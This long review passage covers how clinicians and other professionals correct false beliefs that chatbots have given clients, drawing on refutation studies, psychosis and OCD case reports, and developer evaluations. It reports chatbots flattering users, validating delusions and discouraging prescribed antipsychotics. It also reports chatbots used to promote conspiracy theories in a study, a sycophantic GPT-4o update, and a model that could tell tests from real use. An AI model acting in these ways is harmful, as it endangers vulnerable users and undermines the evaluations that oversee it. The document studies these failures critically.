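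Suppose a chatbot has told a student that a p-value of 0.03 means a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true. The teacher could write: "Many people think a p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true, but it isn't. The calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true and gives the chance of seeing data at least this extreme under that assumption." A textbook definition would contain only the last sentence.

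The texts in *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts* tell a story in which Brandon says that he can rely on other people's vaccinations and another character, Nicole, immediately corrects him. The study's planned sample of 56 people was based on an earlier experiment by Trevors and Kendeou, in which the type of text accounted for about 15% of the variation in knowledge scores. That is a large effect, but the experiment had only 45 participants and compared several kinds of refutation as well as a text without a refutation.

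*Implementing Large Language Models to Support Misconception-Based Collaborative Learning* reports that teaching through misconceptions works across different subjects, but more than half of the research covers Newtonian physics, genetically modified organisms and evolution, and only two quantitative studies concern health care education. The paper proposes that a chatbot play someone with a misconception while groups of students try to correct it. The teacher can then read the transcript to see what the students themselves misunderstood.

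### Dialogue with a second chatbot

A chatbot can also correct a belief. *Tailored Dialogues with Large Language Models to Counter Health Misconceptions*, a trial from Hong Kong by Zhang, Cheung and Cheng, recruited 292 British and American residents aged 18 to 40. Half had a three-round conversation with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash about a health misconception they believed. The other half talked to it about the ethics of AI in education.

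Agreement with the misconception fell by 47% in the first group, and confidence in it fell by 37%. The 47% is a drop in the average rating, such as from 80 to about 42 on a 100-point scale, not the share of people who changed their minds. The comparison group helps rule out the possibility that any chat with an AI would have had this effect, but a good leaflet might have worked as well. The abstract gives no later results.

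Other studies suggest that the content of the conversation matters more than the chatbot. In a 2024 experiment in *Science*, conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 22%. Rani and colleagues report that this effect disappeared when researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without using counterevidence. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the effect remained when people thought they were talking to a human. A professional with the same facts might therefore do as well, though a chatbot has far more time to answer objections.

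*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) compared such dialogues with an irrelevant conversation and with a plain list of information. People who dislike being contradicted may be more likely to drop out of an online study, which would make a correction look more effective than it was. The significant effects remained when the researchers accounted for dropout.

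The results also vary by topic. In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, students who talked to ChatGPT had fewer misconceptions about flu vaccination afterwards (a drop of 0.56 standard deviations), but their misconceptions about climate change stayed the same.

Comparing a chatbot with the material that health services already use is a harder test. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a randomised trial by Sehgal and colleagues, published in June 2026. The trial compared short chatbot conversations with official public health materials among 930 parents hesitant about the HPV vaccine. The chatbots' effect on the parents' intentions faded.

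People may also come to depend on the corrector. Rani and colleagues had 67 people judge news items over a month, first with help from an AI and then without it. Accuracy rose by 21% while the AI was helping, but their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start. Some participants may have lost interest by then, but the study provides no evidence that being corrected by an AI teaches people to spot later errors themselves.

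In most of these experiments, the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue against the false belief. A client who asks an ordinary chatbot a leading question may get agreement instead.

### Correcting beliefs that a chatbot created

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot to create false beliefs and then tried to remove them. They recruited Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a chatbot argue either for or against it. In the first of four studies, with 1,092 participants, the chatbot that argued for the theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale.

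These participants then learned that the AI might have misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second study it fell by 15.4 points, again ending below its starting level. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the second.

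This result is encouraging, but the beliefs were only minutes old. A client may have held a belief for weeks, told their family about it and bought medicine because of it. The second chatbot also had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the instructions to mislead, so it could identify which claims to rebut. A professional who reads the client's conversation gets part of this advantage.

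Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, planted more ordinary errors in 120 participants' chats with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which said, for instance, that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron, or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Later, either Drew, a web page or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the error. Belief in the error fell by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between the three sources of correction.

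People did rate Drew as more trustworthy when it had corrected itself (5.6 out of 7) than when the correction came from elsewhere (about 4.8). Sen and Lee consider this a reason for chatbots to correct their own mistakes. But a doctor might prefer the patient to trust the chatbot a little less, as long as the patient doesn't feel foolish for having believed it.

The table compares these two studies with others that measured a change in belief or willingness.

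| Study | Did a chatbot create the belief? | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Sen and Lee | Yes | Same session |
| Costello and colleagues | Yes | Same session |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not reported | After the dialogue |
| Fasce and colleagues | Not reported | After the consultation |
| Conspiracy dialogues in *Science* | No | Two months |

Belief in the conspiracy theories was still lower after two months, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. *Effects of a theory and evidence based motivational interviewing* followed people in Hong Kong for six months after they used a chatbot trained in motivational interviewing. Their hesitancy about the COVID-19 vaccine decreased, but not significantly more than it did among people who received links to government websites. None of these trials tested a lawyer, accountant or librarian correcting a client.

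### What clinicians say to misinformed patients

In *Clinician-patient communication about cancer treatment misinformation*, Mullis, Fisher and colleagues (2024) recorded 17 cancer clinicians, most of them doctors, on video calls with an actor who played a woman with breast cancer. She asked about three pieces of misinformation, including the claims that vitamin C could work as well as chemotherapy and radiation and that surgery spreads cancer. The researchers stopped any call that reached ten minutes, and calls averaged 9 minutes 28 seconds.

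The clinicians responded by trying to understand the information, correcting it, advising the patient about future searches, and maintaining their relationship with her throughout. To understand the information, some admitted what they didn't know or offered to look up the study with her. Others pointed out what was true, for example that chemotherapy is partly a poison. One clinician compared cancer treatment to weeding a garden, where a few good plants may come out with the weeds. None of them used the word "misinformation".

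The recordings show what clinicians can fit into ten minutes, but not which of these responses work, because nobody measured what a patient believed afterwards. The clinicians had read the scenario at least two days earlier and knew the study was about misconceptions, so they may have been more patient than in a busy clinic.

A patient may also trust a doctor less after hearing that an AI disagrees. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes an experiment in which 135 American adults had a short stress management session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant, which either agreed or disagreed. Because Dr. Alex was a chatbot, the experiment doesn't show how patients react to a real doctor they know.

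*When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that disagreement between a doctor and an AI made the medical advice seem more uncertain, which reduced trust, while agreement made the advice more credible. The paper's abstract says agreement also made the doctor seem lazier, but the university's article says disagreement did. The researchers suggest that doctors explain why an AI might differ, for instance because its data came mostly from white Western patients, but they did not test this advice. The doctor in their experiment had chosen to consult the AI, so a patient who brings a chatbot's opinion from home may see the disagreement differently.

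### How professional guidance compares

InSight+'s *When your patient arrives with an AI self-diagnosis* (2026), from the publisher of the *Medical Journal of Australia*, gives doctors a procedure. The doctor first asks whether the patient used AI, then acknowledges the patient's effort, asks what they typed and why, assesses the chatbot's conclusion against the examination and Australian guidelines, and agrees on a plan. The doctors quoted in the article warn against both dismissing the AI's answer and accepting it uncritically.

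American advice is less uniform. Researchers in California recommend "empathy first, knowledge second", according to TechTarget's *How docs can manage patients consulting AI medical advice*. They want doctors to explain the limits of chatbots and then decide on treatment with the patient. Henry's *Four AI prompts to help prepare for your doctor's appointment*, written for the American Medical Association, instead suggests that patients use a chatbot to list questions for the doctor or make a symptom diary. This might prevent some mistaken beliefs, but the article doesn't tell doctors how to correct them.

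The Australian and Californian advice fits the first two steps of the empathetic refutational interview well but covers the third in less detail. Both sets of advice include explaining that a chatbot can't examine the patient, which is true but doesn't address the patient's belief. The fire experiments and the Romanian trial suggest that doctors should also explain what is wrong with the particular claim and what accounts for the symptoms instead.

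None of this guidance reports a trial of the procedure it recommends. This is common, since *Prevalence of Health Misinformation on Social Media* found plenty of advice for health workers on correcting misinformation but very little research on whether training helps them do it.

### A consultation in ten minutes

Suppose a 34-year-old woman has a ten-minute appointment with her doctor. She has been tired and cold for three months and has heavy periods. Last week's blood tests showed low iron stores, and both thyroid measurements were normal. A chatbot has told her that normal results can miss an underactive thyroid, and she has ordered "thyroid support" capsules online.

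| Minutes | What the doctor does | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Asks what she thinks and whether she used a chatbot | "What do you think is causing this? Many people look it up or ask a chatbot first. Did you?" |
| 1–3 | Finds out her reasons and what she has done | "What made the thyroid seem likely? Have you taken anything for it?" |
| 3–4 | Affirms what is right | "Being tired and cold does fit a thyroid problem, so it made sense to check." |
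| 4–6 | Refutes the claim and gives another explanation | "One thyroid test can miss some cases, so we did two, and both are normal. Your iron is low, probably from your periods, and that can make you tired and cold." |
| 6–8 | Asks about other causes of low iron and agrees treatment | "Let's treat the iron. Please don't take the capsules, because some contain thyroid hormone." |
| 8–9 | Checks what she now believes | "If you were still tired next month, what would you think the reason was?" |
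| 9–10 | Arranges the follow-up | "We'll repeat the blood test, and I'd like to hear how you feel." |

No trial has tested this exact sequence. The sequence follows the empathetic refutational interview and adds the alternative explanation from the fire experiments. The doctor asks about the capsules early because they could harm the patient even if she changes her mind about her thyroid.

In the ninth minute, the doctor asks the patient to explain a future symptom, a question that resembles the ones about the fire. If the doctor had asked, "Do you understand that your thyroid is normal?", the patient could have said yes and still blamed her thyroid the next time she felt tired. Her explanation of a future symptom gives the doctor a better chance of noticing that she still holds the belief.

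The clinicians in the actor study needed nearly all of the ten minutes, even though they didn't examine anyone. If the patient has a second problem, or wants to go through a long conversation with the chatbot, the doctor may have to deal with the capsules and the iron first and book another appointment for the rest. The sequence also requires a patient who can weigh the evidence and stop checking once she has an answer, and someone with a delusion or a compulsion to seek reassurance may not be able to do that.

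At the follow-up, the doctor should ask again what she thinks caused the tiredness, since the effect of a correction can fade. If her iron has recovered and she feels better, her own experience supports the doctor's explanation. If she is still exhausted despite the recovery in her iron, the explanation was wrong or incomplete, and they need to look for another cause.

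## What changes when the belief is a delusion or the checking is compulsive?

A clear explanation often corrects a mistaken belief, but it can fail when the belief is a delusion or the client checks compulsively. A person with a delusion may explain the evidence away or work it into the belief. A person who checks compulsively may accept the explanation and feel relieved briefly, then need to hear it again. Clinicians have established treatments for both problems, but no trials seem to have tested how to adapt them for patients who use chatbots yet.

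### How a delusion differs from a mistake

A delusion is a belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it, and that other people of the same culture or religion don't share. Suppose a chatbot has convinced a patient that she has thyroid disease. If she changes her mind when she sees normal test results, she was mistaken but not delusional. But if she decides that the laboratory altered the results to stop her from completing a secret mission, more test results are unlikely to help.

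Certainty alone doesn't make a belief a delusion. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) proposes an interview about chatbot use that borrows from an existing scale for rating beliefs. The scale covers how convinced the patient is, how fixed the belief is and what the patient does because of it. If a sycophantic chatbot made people surer that they were right in a quarrel, they would score higher on conviction, but most could presumably still imagine being wrong.

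### How a chatbot may strengthen a delusion

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest how a delusion might develop through chatbot use. Someone uses a chatbot for work or homework, comes to trust it and starts to discuss personal or philosophical matters. When they mention an unusual idea, a friend might object, but the chatbot agrees and perhaps invents facts that support it. The chatbot is available all night, so the person may sleep less and see fewer people who would disagree, which can strengthen the delusion. The illness may also come first, because early symptoms can lead someone to use a chatbot heavily.

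Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations of this kind in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. According to *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026), the logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The conversations averaged 82 messages, whereas more than half of the ordinary health conversations that Paruchuri and colleagues studied had only one turn.

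*DelusionEval* (2026) had current models write the next reply in 677 conversation histories built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals. The replies still showed behaviours associated with such spirals. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that three versions of ChatGPT often responded inappropriately, or only partly appropriately, to psychotic messages, though GPT-5 did better than the free version. Neither study measured how such replies affect the people who read them.

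### A man who asked ChatGPT about mania

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department in England. About a week earlier he had taken a large amount of psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms), along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had then slept about five hours in six nights. He believed his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that it should be studied because of its link with AI. During that week he had long, emotional conversations with GPT-4o.

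He later gave the doctors a transcript. ChatGPT had offered some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But it also told him "You're not lost in delusion" and suggested that he might be at the frontier of human consciousness. When he asked what mania was, it treated the question as evidence that he was well, replying that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care. ChatGPT also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that the doctors had prescribed, and he refused it, citing the chatbot's advice.

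The doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act. On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". He improved over two weeks. During a later stay in a private hospital he stopped taking the drug and still recovered.

Shah and Morrin think the drugs he took at the event were the more likely cause, and they diagnosed a substance-induced manic episode. Lack of sleep may also have contributed, along with stress from work, gambling debts and the death of a parent a few years earlier. The ban on ChatGPT coincided with medication and better sleep, so we can't tell from this case whether the ban helped. But the transcript shows that ChatGPT argued against the diagnosis and treatment while the man was still in the emergency department.

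### Cause, amplifier or subject matter

Psychiatrists and psychologists disagree about whether chatbots cause psychosis, worsen it or merely give it a theme. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long built films, radio and television into their delusions. They expect chatbots to appear in delusions too, but accept the important difference that a chatbot, unlike a television broadcast, can reply to someone who describes a delusion and may agree with it.

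The best figures so far come from the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that 28 of them had psychosis linked to chatbot use. The researchers judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of these patients and was the subject of the delusion in 21%. That leaves about four people whose symptoms it could have brought on. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it, which supports Carlbring and Andersson's point that a technology can supply the theme of a delusion without the person conversing with it.

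Of the 28 patients whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in the early stages are vulnerable because they are looking for an explanation of what is happening to them. They may also simply be younger and use chatbots more.

Of the 28 cases, 24 came after GPT-4o was released in May 2024, and the researchers note that model's sycophancy. The period after its release makes up a little over half of the study, so about 16 cases would have fallen in it if they had been spread evenly. But chatbot use was growing anyway, and doctors may have started asking about it more often.

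The total is probably too low, since doctors can record chatbot use only if they know about it. Still, John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, expected a wave of such patients after reading the news but didn't see one, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). Shah and Morrin cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania, though many of them might have been ill even without ChatGPT.

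*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a chatbot is more likely to have caused the psychosis. A 26-year-old woman who had never had psychosis came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother, and the chatbot reassured her that she wasn't crazy. But she had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant. So far, there is stronger evidence that chatbots worsen psychosis in people who are already ill or becoming ill than that they cause it. Even the evidence for worsening rests largely on clinicians' judgement, and the Vanderbilt researchers used a rating system that nobody has clinically validated.

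### What Korean psychiatrists saw

In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* (2026), Kim, An and colleagues surveyed 408 South Korean psychiatrists and trainees between October and December 2025. They analysed written answers from 311, including 218 who described memorable experiences with generative AI.

Some patients had benefited from chatbots. One wrote down a situation and the feelings it caused, then asked ChatGPT to help organise them rather than offer comfort. The psychiatrist saw this patient's symptoms improve. Another patient sought treatment because an AI advised it. A third, who had suicidal thoughts, got a crisis hotline number from a chatbot and then reached services.

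Other patients had deteriorated. One asked ChatGPT about a medication, learned that the dose was not high and took an overdose. Other psychiatrists described delusions that a chatbot had reinforced and patients who spent most of the day talking to one. One psychiatrist noticed that patients talked to ChatGPT more whenever they relapsed, and thought this might help predict relapses. If so, heavy use may sometimes be a symptom of the illness rather than a cause.

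One patient was angry and no longer trusted the attending psychiatrist because ChatGPT had suggested a different diagnosis. The doctor who reported the case said the psychiatrist's diagnosis was correct. The patient had told ChatGPT only about the symptoms they acknowledged having.

The participants in the Oxford experiment also left out symptoms, but a doctor could have drawn out many of them with a few questions. A psychiatric patient may not recognise a symptom as one, so further questions from a chatbot may not help. The man in Shah and Morrin's case had some insight into his insomnia but little into his other symptoms, and his partner and a friend were the ones who worried about his behaviour.

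Kim and colleagues asked for memorable experiences, so their survey can't show whether benefit or harm is more common. They also did not see any of the chats, and many answers were brief.

### Why another reassuring answer feeds the doubt

In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), unwanted thoughts cause distress, and the person tries to relieve it with repeated acts such as washing, checking or asking for reassurance. Many people with OCD suspect that their fear is excessive, so they may not need convincing. Zaboski and colleagues give the example of someone who touches a door handle and fears they have caught HIV. The cycle could go like this:

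1. The thought of infection makes the person very anxious.
2. The person asks a chatbot, which correctly answers that HIV doesn't spread that way.
3. The anxiety drops within seconds, and this relief makes the person more likely to ask again next time.
4. The person doesn't learn that they could have tolerated the doubt without an answer.
5. A new doubt appears, such as whether a small cut on the finger makes a difference, and the person asks again.

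The chatbot's answer is accurate, so a more accurate chatbot wouldn't break the cycle of compulsive checking. A doctor who gives the same answer for the tenth time also keeps it going. Health anxiety can work the same way. A repeat blood test might reassure most patients, but it gives someone with severe health anxiety another result to doubt.

A chatbot will answer at any hour, even after relatives have grown tired or refused, and a person seeking reassurance can rephrase the question until the reply feels certain enough. A sycophantic chatbot may also treat the fear as reasonable and list unlikely ways it could come true. Clinicians have seen patients, including some in a Danish study of psychiatric records, use chatbots for compulsive reassurance. However, Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has shown that a chatbot's reassurance interferes with treatment. *Generative AI,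 cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* also notes that there is no direct evidence yet that generative AI causes cyberchondria.

### What clinicians do about a delusion

If a clinician argues with a delusion, the patient may stop listening, but agreeing with it could strengthen it. Carlbring and Andersson recommend combining support with gentle confrontation. *The Parallel Consultation* describes how a clinician can begin by treating chatbot use as normal, asking what the patient gets from it before raising concerns, and inviting the patient to bring in the conversations. They can then look at the evidence together. For instance, the clinician might ask whether the patient had told the chatbot how little they had slept, and what else could explain the feeling of sudden insight.

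*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes this approach with a 19-year-old man who believed that online media contained coded messages for him. He avoided drinking water because he feared it would dissolve the messages. He spent several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses of his antipsychotic.

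Noah's team told him they were concerned that the chatbot's advice to stop his medication had put his health at risk, but they didn't debate whether he was right. In weekly sessions, they explained why chatbots tend to agree with people. With his and his parents' agreement, they switched him to long-acting injections, so he no longer had to decide every day whether to take a tablet. He also agreed to delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory, use it only for short supervised tasks and join a support group. Over about three months his conviction weakened, and he complained that the chatbot had misled him. The injections alone might explain much of this change, because he was now getting his medication reliably.

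### What clinicians do about compulsive checking

In exposure and response prevention, the main psychological treatment for OCD, patients face what they fear and refrain from the compulsion. Zaboski and colleagues suggest applying this to chatbot use in small steps. The patient first records when and why they ask the chatbot questions. They then limit themselves to one question, without following up or rephrasing. Later they make minor decisions before asking, and eventually without asking. After each step, they check whether the feared outcome happened and whether they could bear the uncertainty.

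Relatives need to know about the plan, because a patient who stops asking the chatbot for reassurance may start asking them. Patients can also instruct a chatbot not to give reassurance, but the instruction may not always work, and checking whether it still does can become another compulsion.

The patient doesn't have to give up every use of the chatbot. Zaboski and colleagues suggest asking how the patient knew when to stop. Someone who used it to write an email stops when the email is finished, while someone who seeks reassurance stops when the answer feels right.

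The table shows where these steps come from and how much evidence there is for them in people who use chatbots.

| Step | Basis | Evidence with chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Asking without confrontation | Expert advice | No trial |
| Exploring the evidence together | General principles of psychotherapy | No trial |
| Limiting chatbot use in psychosis | Reducing stress and stimulation in acute illness | Two case reports, with medication and other care |
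| Antipsychotic medication | Established treatment for psychosis and mania | The same two case reports |
| Limiting questions in OCD | Exposure and response prevention, which has large effects in meta-analyses | None |
| Asking relatives to stop giving reassurance | Research on families of people with OCD | None |

Gradual limits are not enough if a patient may be suicidal. Zaboski and colleagues advise clinicians to ask directly whether the patient has discussed suicide or self-harm with a chatbot and how it responded. Clinicians also need to distinguish suicidal thoughts from the unwanted thoughts of causing harm that frighten many people with OCD. A patient with suicidal thoughts may need urgent protection, whereas reassurance can reinforce the unwanted thoughts of OCD.

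## What do professionals see that developers do not?

A developer can read a user's conversation with a chatbot but seldom learns what the user left out, what they understood or what happened to them afterwards. A doctor, lawyer or teacher may find out some of this without seeing the conversation. A downstream signal is evidence of a model's failure that appears in the user's life after the conversation and is observed by someone other than the developer. A blood test that shows liver damage or a penalty for a late tax return can be a downstream signal.

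### What a developer can observe

Before a release, developers give the model prepared questions and score its replies. They may also test it on a small share of users and track how much those users use it and whether they rate its replies thumbs up or down. After the release, programs can scan conversations for signs of trouble. Anthropic, for example, uses a small AI model to detect talk of suicide or self-harm in conversations on its website, and shows the user a banner with helplines when it finds any.

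Scans can also look for false beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives criteria for choosing conversations to review, such as the AI endorsing an unfounded belief without any caveat, or the user building on a false claim that the AI supported. But a scan can detect that a user accepted a claim only if the user writes something that reveals it, and many users in the health conversations that Paruchuri and colleagues studied never replied to the answer.

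OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

OpenAI warns that such rare signs are hard to count, because a system that catches most real cases will also flag some people who are well. In a hypothetical group of a million people, 300 have signs of psychosis or mania, and the system detects 240 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the others, or about 500 people, it will flag about 740 in total. That is 0.07% of the group, and about two-thirds of those flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI doesn't explain whether it corrected its own estimate for false alarms.

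### The update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company did not catch this before release. The prepared tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. The company trusted the users' reactions and released the update.

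Users' approval had probably also helped cause the problem. The update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy. Developers who make a model too agreeable by training it to be liked are unlikely to discover the problem by asking whether users like it.

OpenAI finished releasing the update to everyone on a Friday, concluded by Sunday from early use and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended, and began to withdraw the update on Monday. Doctors could hardly have noticed the problem sooner. A patient who stopped taking a medicine that weekend because ChatGPT encouraged it might not have relapsed for weeks, and the doctor would have had no way to know that the model had just changed.

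OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after detecting a change in the model's replies, but that change doesn't show what happened to the people who followed them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Silberling (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that OpenAI kept the model itself available until February 2026, when it still scored higher for sycophancy than any of the company's other models.

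### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure now

Developers now test much more of what matters to professionals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes a test in which a program plays a user with mental health problems in long conversations, and OpenAI counts how many of the model's replies comply with OpenAI's policies. It also reports that the model scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a test of how well a model helps clinicians, up from 60.5 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

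OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports tests on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Another AI model with web access checked the answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of factual errors was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's. Professionals should therefore encounter fewer false beliefs. But the tests scored only the replies and didn't measure whether people understood them or acted on them sensibly.

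OpenAI also tests its models on past conversations in which users reported a factual error. This collection can contain only errors that somebody noticed. Learners in the statistics experiment by Li and colleagues rarely reported errors, even for a small bonus. The most convincing errors are therefore probably the least likely to enter the collection.

A developer's own tests sometimes give conflicting results. In the August tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users. The simulated conversations may have been harsher than real ones, or the trial may have missed an increase. OpenAI promised to investigate.

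Anthropic's tests of its late-2025 models also had mixed results. One Claude model acted out a worrying scenario with the model being tested over dozens of exchanges, and another graded the transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and two related models scored 70% to 85% lower than the older Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. Anthropic then had the models continue real conversations that users had held with older versions of Claude and shared through a feedback button. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in only 10% of them. Anthropic hadn't chosen these conversations because they had gone wrong, so some may have needed little correction, but it still saw significant room for improvement.

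Newer models do better on sycophancy. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a marked improvement in Claude Sonnet 5 over its predecessor. It also found that the model could largely tell a test from real use, but that this only modestly affected its behavior. If those effects grow, test scores will become a less reliable guide to what chatbots tell clients at home. Anthropic's standard tests in September 2026 still covered users' wellbeing.

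More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI in the months before October 2025 by writing example replies, rating the chatbot's replies or giving other advice. When several rated the same reply, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. But OpenAI describes them as judging conversations, not reporting on their own patients. A psychiatrist who judges a conversation reads the same text as the developer and can't examine the user.

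### Failures that a conversation log does not show

A chat log can look fine even when the user ended up worse off. The table lists four ways this can happen and what a professional might notice in each case.

| What went wrong | What the log contains | What a professional may see |
|---|---|---|
| The user left out an important fact | A reasonable answer to an incomplete question | The missing symptom, medicine or document |
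| The user misunderstood a correct answer | A correct answer | The client's own version of the answer |
| The user was satisfied with a false answer | Thanks, a good rating or no reply | A test result or record that contradicts the belief |
| The harm came later | A conversation that ended normally | The illness, the penalty or the other side's response |

Someone who reads a chat log may notice that the user gave few details, but can't tell which missing detail matters. The account from the South Korean patient who told ChatGPT only about the symptoms they acknowledged may have seemed complete. The patient's psychiatrist could observe their behavior and ask relatives about other symptoms.

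A misunderstanding is just as hard for developers to find. In the Oxford experiment, people often failed to name a relevant condition that the chatbot had mentioned, and a developer who scored only the chatbot's side would have counted those conversations as successes. A doctor who asks patients to repeat the advice in their own words hears the version they will act on. But the doctor can't tell from this alone whether the chatbot was wrong or the patient misread it.

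Satisfied users can mislead a developer. A company that judged chatbots by ratings and return visits would have preferred the sycophantic one in the quarrel experiment by Cheng and colleagues. A normal thyroid result gives a doctor evidence that doesn't depend on how much the patient liked the chatbot. Therapists don't always have such evidence, because a client who describes a quarrel gives the therapist only one side of it, just as they gave the chatbot.

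When harm comes after the conversation, the developer finds out only if the user returns and writes about it. Unless the man in Henan later told the AI program about his liver, its developer had only his question about tiredness and the program's answer.

Other harms build up gradually. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people, all of which can develop without a single unsafe message. A developer could see some signs of this in the log, such as someone writing to the chatbot at four every morning. But that person might be a nurse on night shifts, and a partner or family doctor would know whether they were. OpenAI has begun to address this with a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations, which may help people who keep returning to ChatGPT. It can't help someone who asks once or moves to another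 company's chatbot.

Professionals also miss some of what patients tell chatbots. Some patients admit to using one but don't reveal what they said, which *The Parallel Consultation* counts as missing clinical evidence. Even a transcript may not be enough. The man with mania whom Shah and Morrin treated gave them one, and in it he never asked the chatbot to be especially supportive, but they couldn't rule out that he had done so in a separate chat. OpenAI might have been able to check, but only the hospital could examine him and speak to his partner.

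### The man who replaced his salt

Doctors can establish a lot without seeing a patient's conversation with a chatbot, as in the case of a man who took sodium bromide after asking ChatGPT about salt. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, describes how the 60-year-old came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first reported taking no medicines or supplements.

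His blood test showed too much chloride, which didn't fit his other results. The usual laboratory test can register bromide as chloride, so the doctors and a poison control service suspected bromide poisoning, or bromism, which can cause paranoia and hallucinations. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the upper limit of normal. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the doctors held him involuntarily. He recovered over three weeks with fluids and an antipsychotic, and stayed well after he stopped the drug.

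The patient could explain what had happened only after he improved. He had read that table salt, which is sodium chloride, was bad for him, so he decided to remove chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide could replace chloride. For three months, he replaced salt with sodium bromide he had bought online.

The doctors had no record of the patient's conversation, so they tried to reconstruct it. They worked out from the dates that he had probably used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, then asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride. The reply included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

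The doctors' reconstruction shows that ChatGPT could suggest bromide, but not what it told this man. They may have used a different version from his, and they didn't have his earlier messages, which could have influenced the answer. They could have roughly estimated how likely a dangerous answer was by asking both versions many times, with and without a mention of food, and counting how often bromide came up without a warning, though they still couldn't have known which answer he received.

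Eichenberger and colleagues think that the answer he read probably concerned another use of bromide, such as cleaning. If so, he may have taken a correct statement about chemistry as advice about food, and a question from ChatGPT about the purpose might have prevented the misunderstanding. But if he had told ChatGPT that he wanted to eat the substitute and it still recommended bromide, it gave dangerous advice, which is a far more serious error. A developer would want to know which of these happened.

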